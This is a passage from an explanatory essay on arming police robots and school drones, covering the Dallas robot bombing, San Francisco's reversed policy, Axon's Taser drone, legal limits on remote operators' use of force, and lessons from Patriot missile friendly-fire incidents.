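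Police officers chose the target, steered the robot and set off the explosive. The case therefore raises few of the worries about machine autonomy that Directive 3000.09 addresses. The hard question is whether the officers had to kill the man at that moment.

In November 2022, San Francisco's elected supervisors approved a policy that let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and other options would not work. Only a few high-ranking officers could authorise it. The supervisors reversed the decision a week later after a public backlash. Police in nearby Oakland had also sought permission for armed robots that year but dropped the idea.

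Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons, announced in June 2022 that it was developing a drone with a Taser to stop mass shootings. Shortly before, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Isaacs and colleagues report that Axon's own ethics board had rejected a Taser drone, citing weak oversight of police and the legal doctrines that protect officers from lawsuits. Most of the board resigned over the announcement. Axon paused the project but did not rule it out, and later bought a company that sells drones with a device that distracts people with very loud bangs.

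The idea of a school drone has continued with Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company that keeps drones in boxes inside schools. In an attack, its remote pilots would fly them at the gunman to distract him, fire pepper rounds at him or ram him. The company says a drone could reach an attacker within about 15 seconds. Florida's legislature funded a trial in 2025. US law generally forbids flying drones with dangerous weapons, but federal aviation rules do not govern flights inside a building.

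Sinclair proposes that the more autonomous a robot is, the less lethal its weapons should be. A remote-controlled robot working alongside an officer could use deadly force in some circumstances, but an autonomous robot should not carry weapons designed only to kill. The rule sensibly limits the harm that a software error can cause. But it would allow a repeat of Dallas, because it does not restrict remote-controlled robots more tightly than officers with guns.

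Isaacs and colleagues see a strong case for never arming police robots. An operator may find it easier to hurt a figure on a screen, and several people taking part in the decision may each feel less responsible for it. They acknowledge that people in a calm control room might also make better decisions. If a city does arm robots, they suggest four conditions:

- strong duties to calm the situation first;
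- possibly, permission to use a robot's weapon only where it would replace lethal force with something less lethal;
- a lock on the weapon until a ranking supervisor approves its use;
- an independent, public review each time.

The second condition is important because a safer weapon is also easier to justify using. If stun drones prevented five police shootings a year but also stunned 200 people whom officers would otherwise have talked down, they might not reduce harm overall.

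### Self-defence from a safe distance

US law gives officers considerable latitude to use force because they face danger and must decide quickly. Courts judge them as officers "on the scene" who may fear for their lives. An operator in a control room faces no such danger. A person who shoots at a police robot is destroying property, and the operator cannot claim self-defence on the robot's behalf. According to this argument, a remote operator should have less freedom to use force than an officer in the street.

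Isaacs and colleagues apply the same reasoning to searches. US officers may pat down someone they have stopped if they reasonably suspect the person is armed and dangerous. This power exists to protect officers, so there is little reason to extend it to a stop by a robot. Officers who make an arrest in a home may also look through it briefly for anyone who might attack them. If a robot made the arrest, this search would make sense only if police had reason to think there were other people inside whom it could protect.

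A police operator who is in no danger may still be justified in using force to protect other people. The law has long allowed force in defence of others, so an operator who could stop a gunman moving through a school has the same justification as an officer at the door.

Dallas was a harder case because Johnson was barricaded when the robot reached him. The police chief said the other options would have put officers in grave danger. If someone had to go in soon, sending the robot protected that person. If police could have kept the building surrounded and waited, the danger to officers would have come mostly from their decision to go in. But Johnson said he had planted bombs, so waiting could also have been risky.

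A fair rule would probably let an operator cite danger to other people as a reason for using a robot's force only if the danger was immediate and the force was needed to stop it. The operator could not cite fear for the robot, or for officers who were free to stay back. The rule would usually permit using a drone to stop an active school shooter and forbid using one against a lone man behind a locked door.

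### When a crew has about a minute to decide

Military operators under time pressure can approve a system's mistake. This happened early in the Iraq war with the US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radar missile diving towards the battery. The signal that should have identified the jet as friendly was not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed that they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen.

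A British inquiry found several causes besides the missing signal. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, the crew's training had not prepared them for false alarms, and the battery lacked the communication links that could have given it a wider picture. The crew could have rejected the classification, but they had little information that would have led them to do so.

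Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, thinking that a person would still have to decide whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it launched.

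The Pentagon's Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot system had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also noted that Patriot had so many chances to observe friendly aircraft that even a very rare error could be expected to kill someone. Live facial recognition has the same problem on a different scale because its cameras scan millions of people who are not on a watchlist.

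Agreement between several sources can also mislead someone who has to decide quickly. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested the enemy was close, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but argues that humans must keep the decision to kill.

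Ramos also suggests that autonomous weapons may suit the open sky better than a city street, because the sky contains less to confuse the sensors. Even there, identification went badly wrong in the Patriot cases. It would be much harder in a school corridor during an attack, with students running, teachers carrying things and perhaps an off-duty officer holding a gun.

A pilot who attacks the wrong person in that corridor could disable the only officer trying to stop the gunman. Unlike the Patriot crew, the pilot is not in danger and can risk the drone by flying it closer for a better look. The pressure to act comes entirely from the danger to the people in the building. If the gunman is still shooting, someone could die during even a few seconds of checking.

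A school or police force considering such drones should therefore test the pilots before arming the drones. It could stage surprise exercises with a gunman, an armed plainclothes officer and students holding phones, and measure how quickly the pilots stop the gunman and how often they attack someone else. Some exercises should include a false report from the gunshot detector or a lost video link. The weapon should also stay locked unless someone approves its use in time, so that a misunderstanding like the one over the Patriot launchers cannot cause it to fire.
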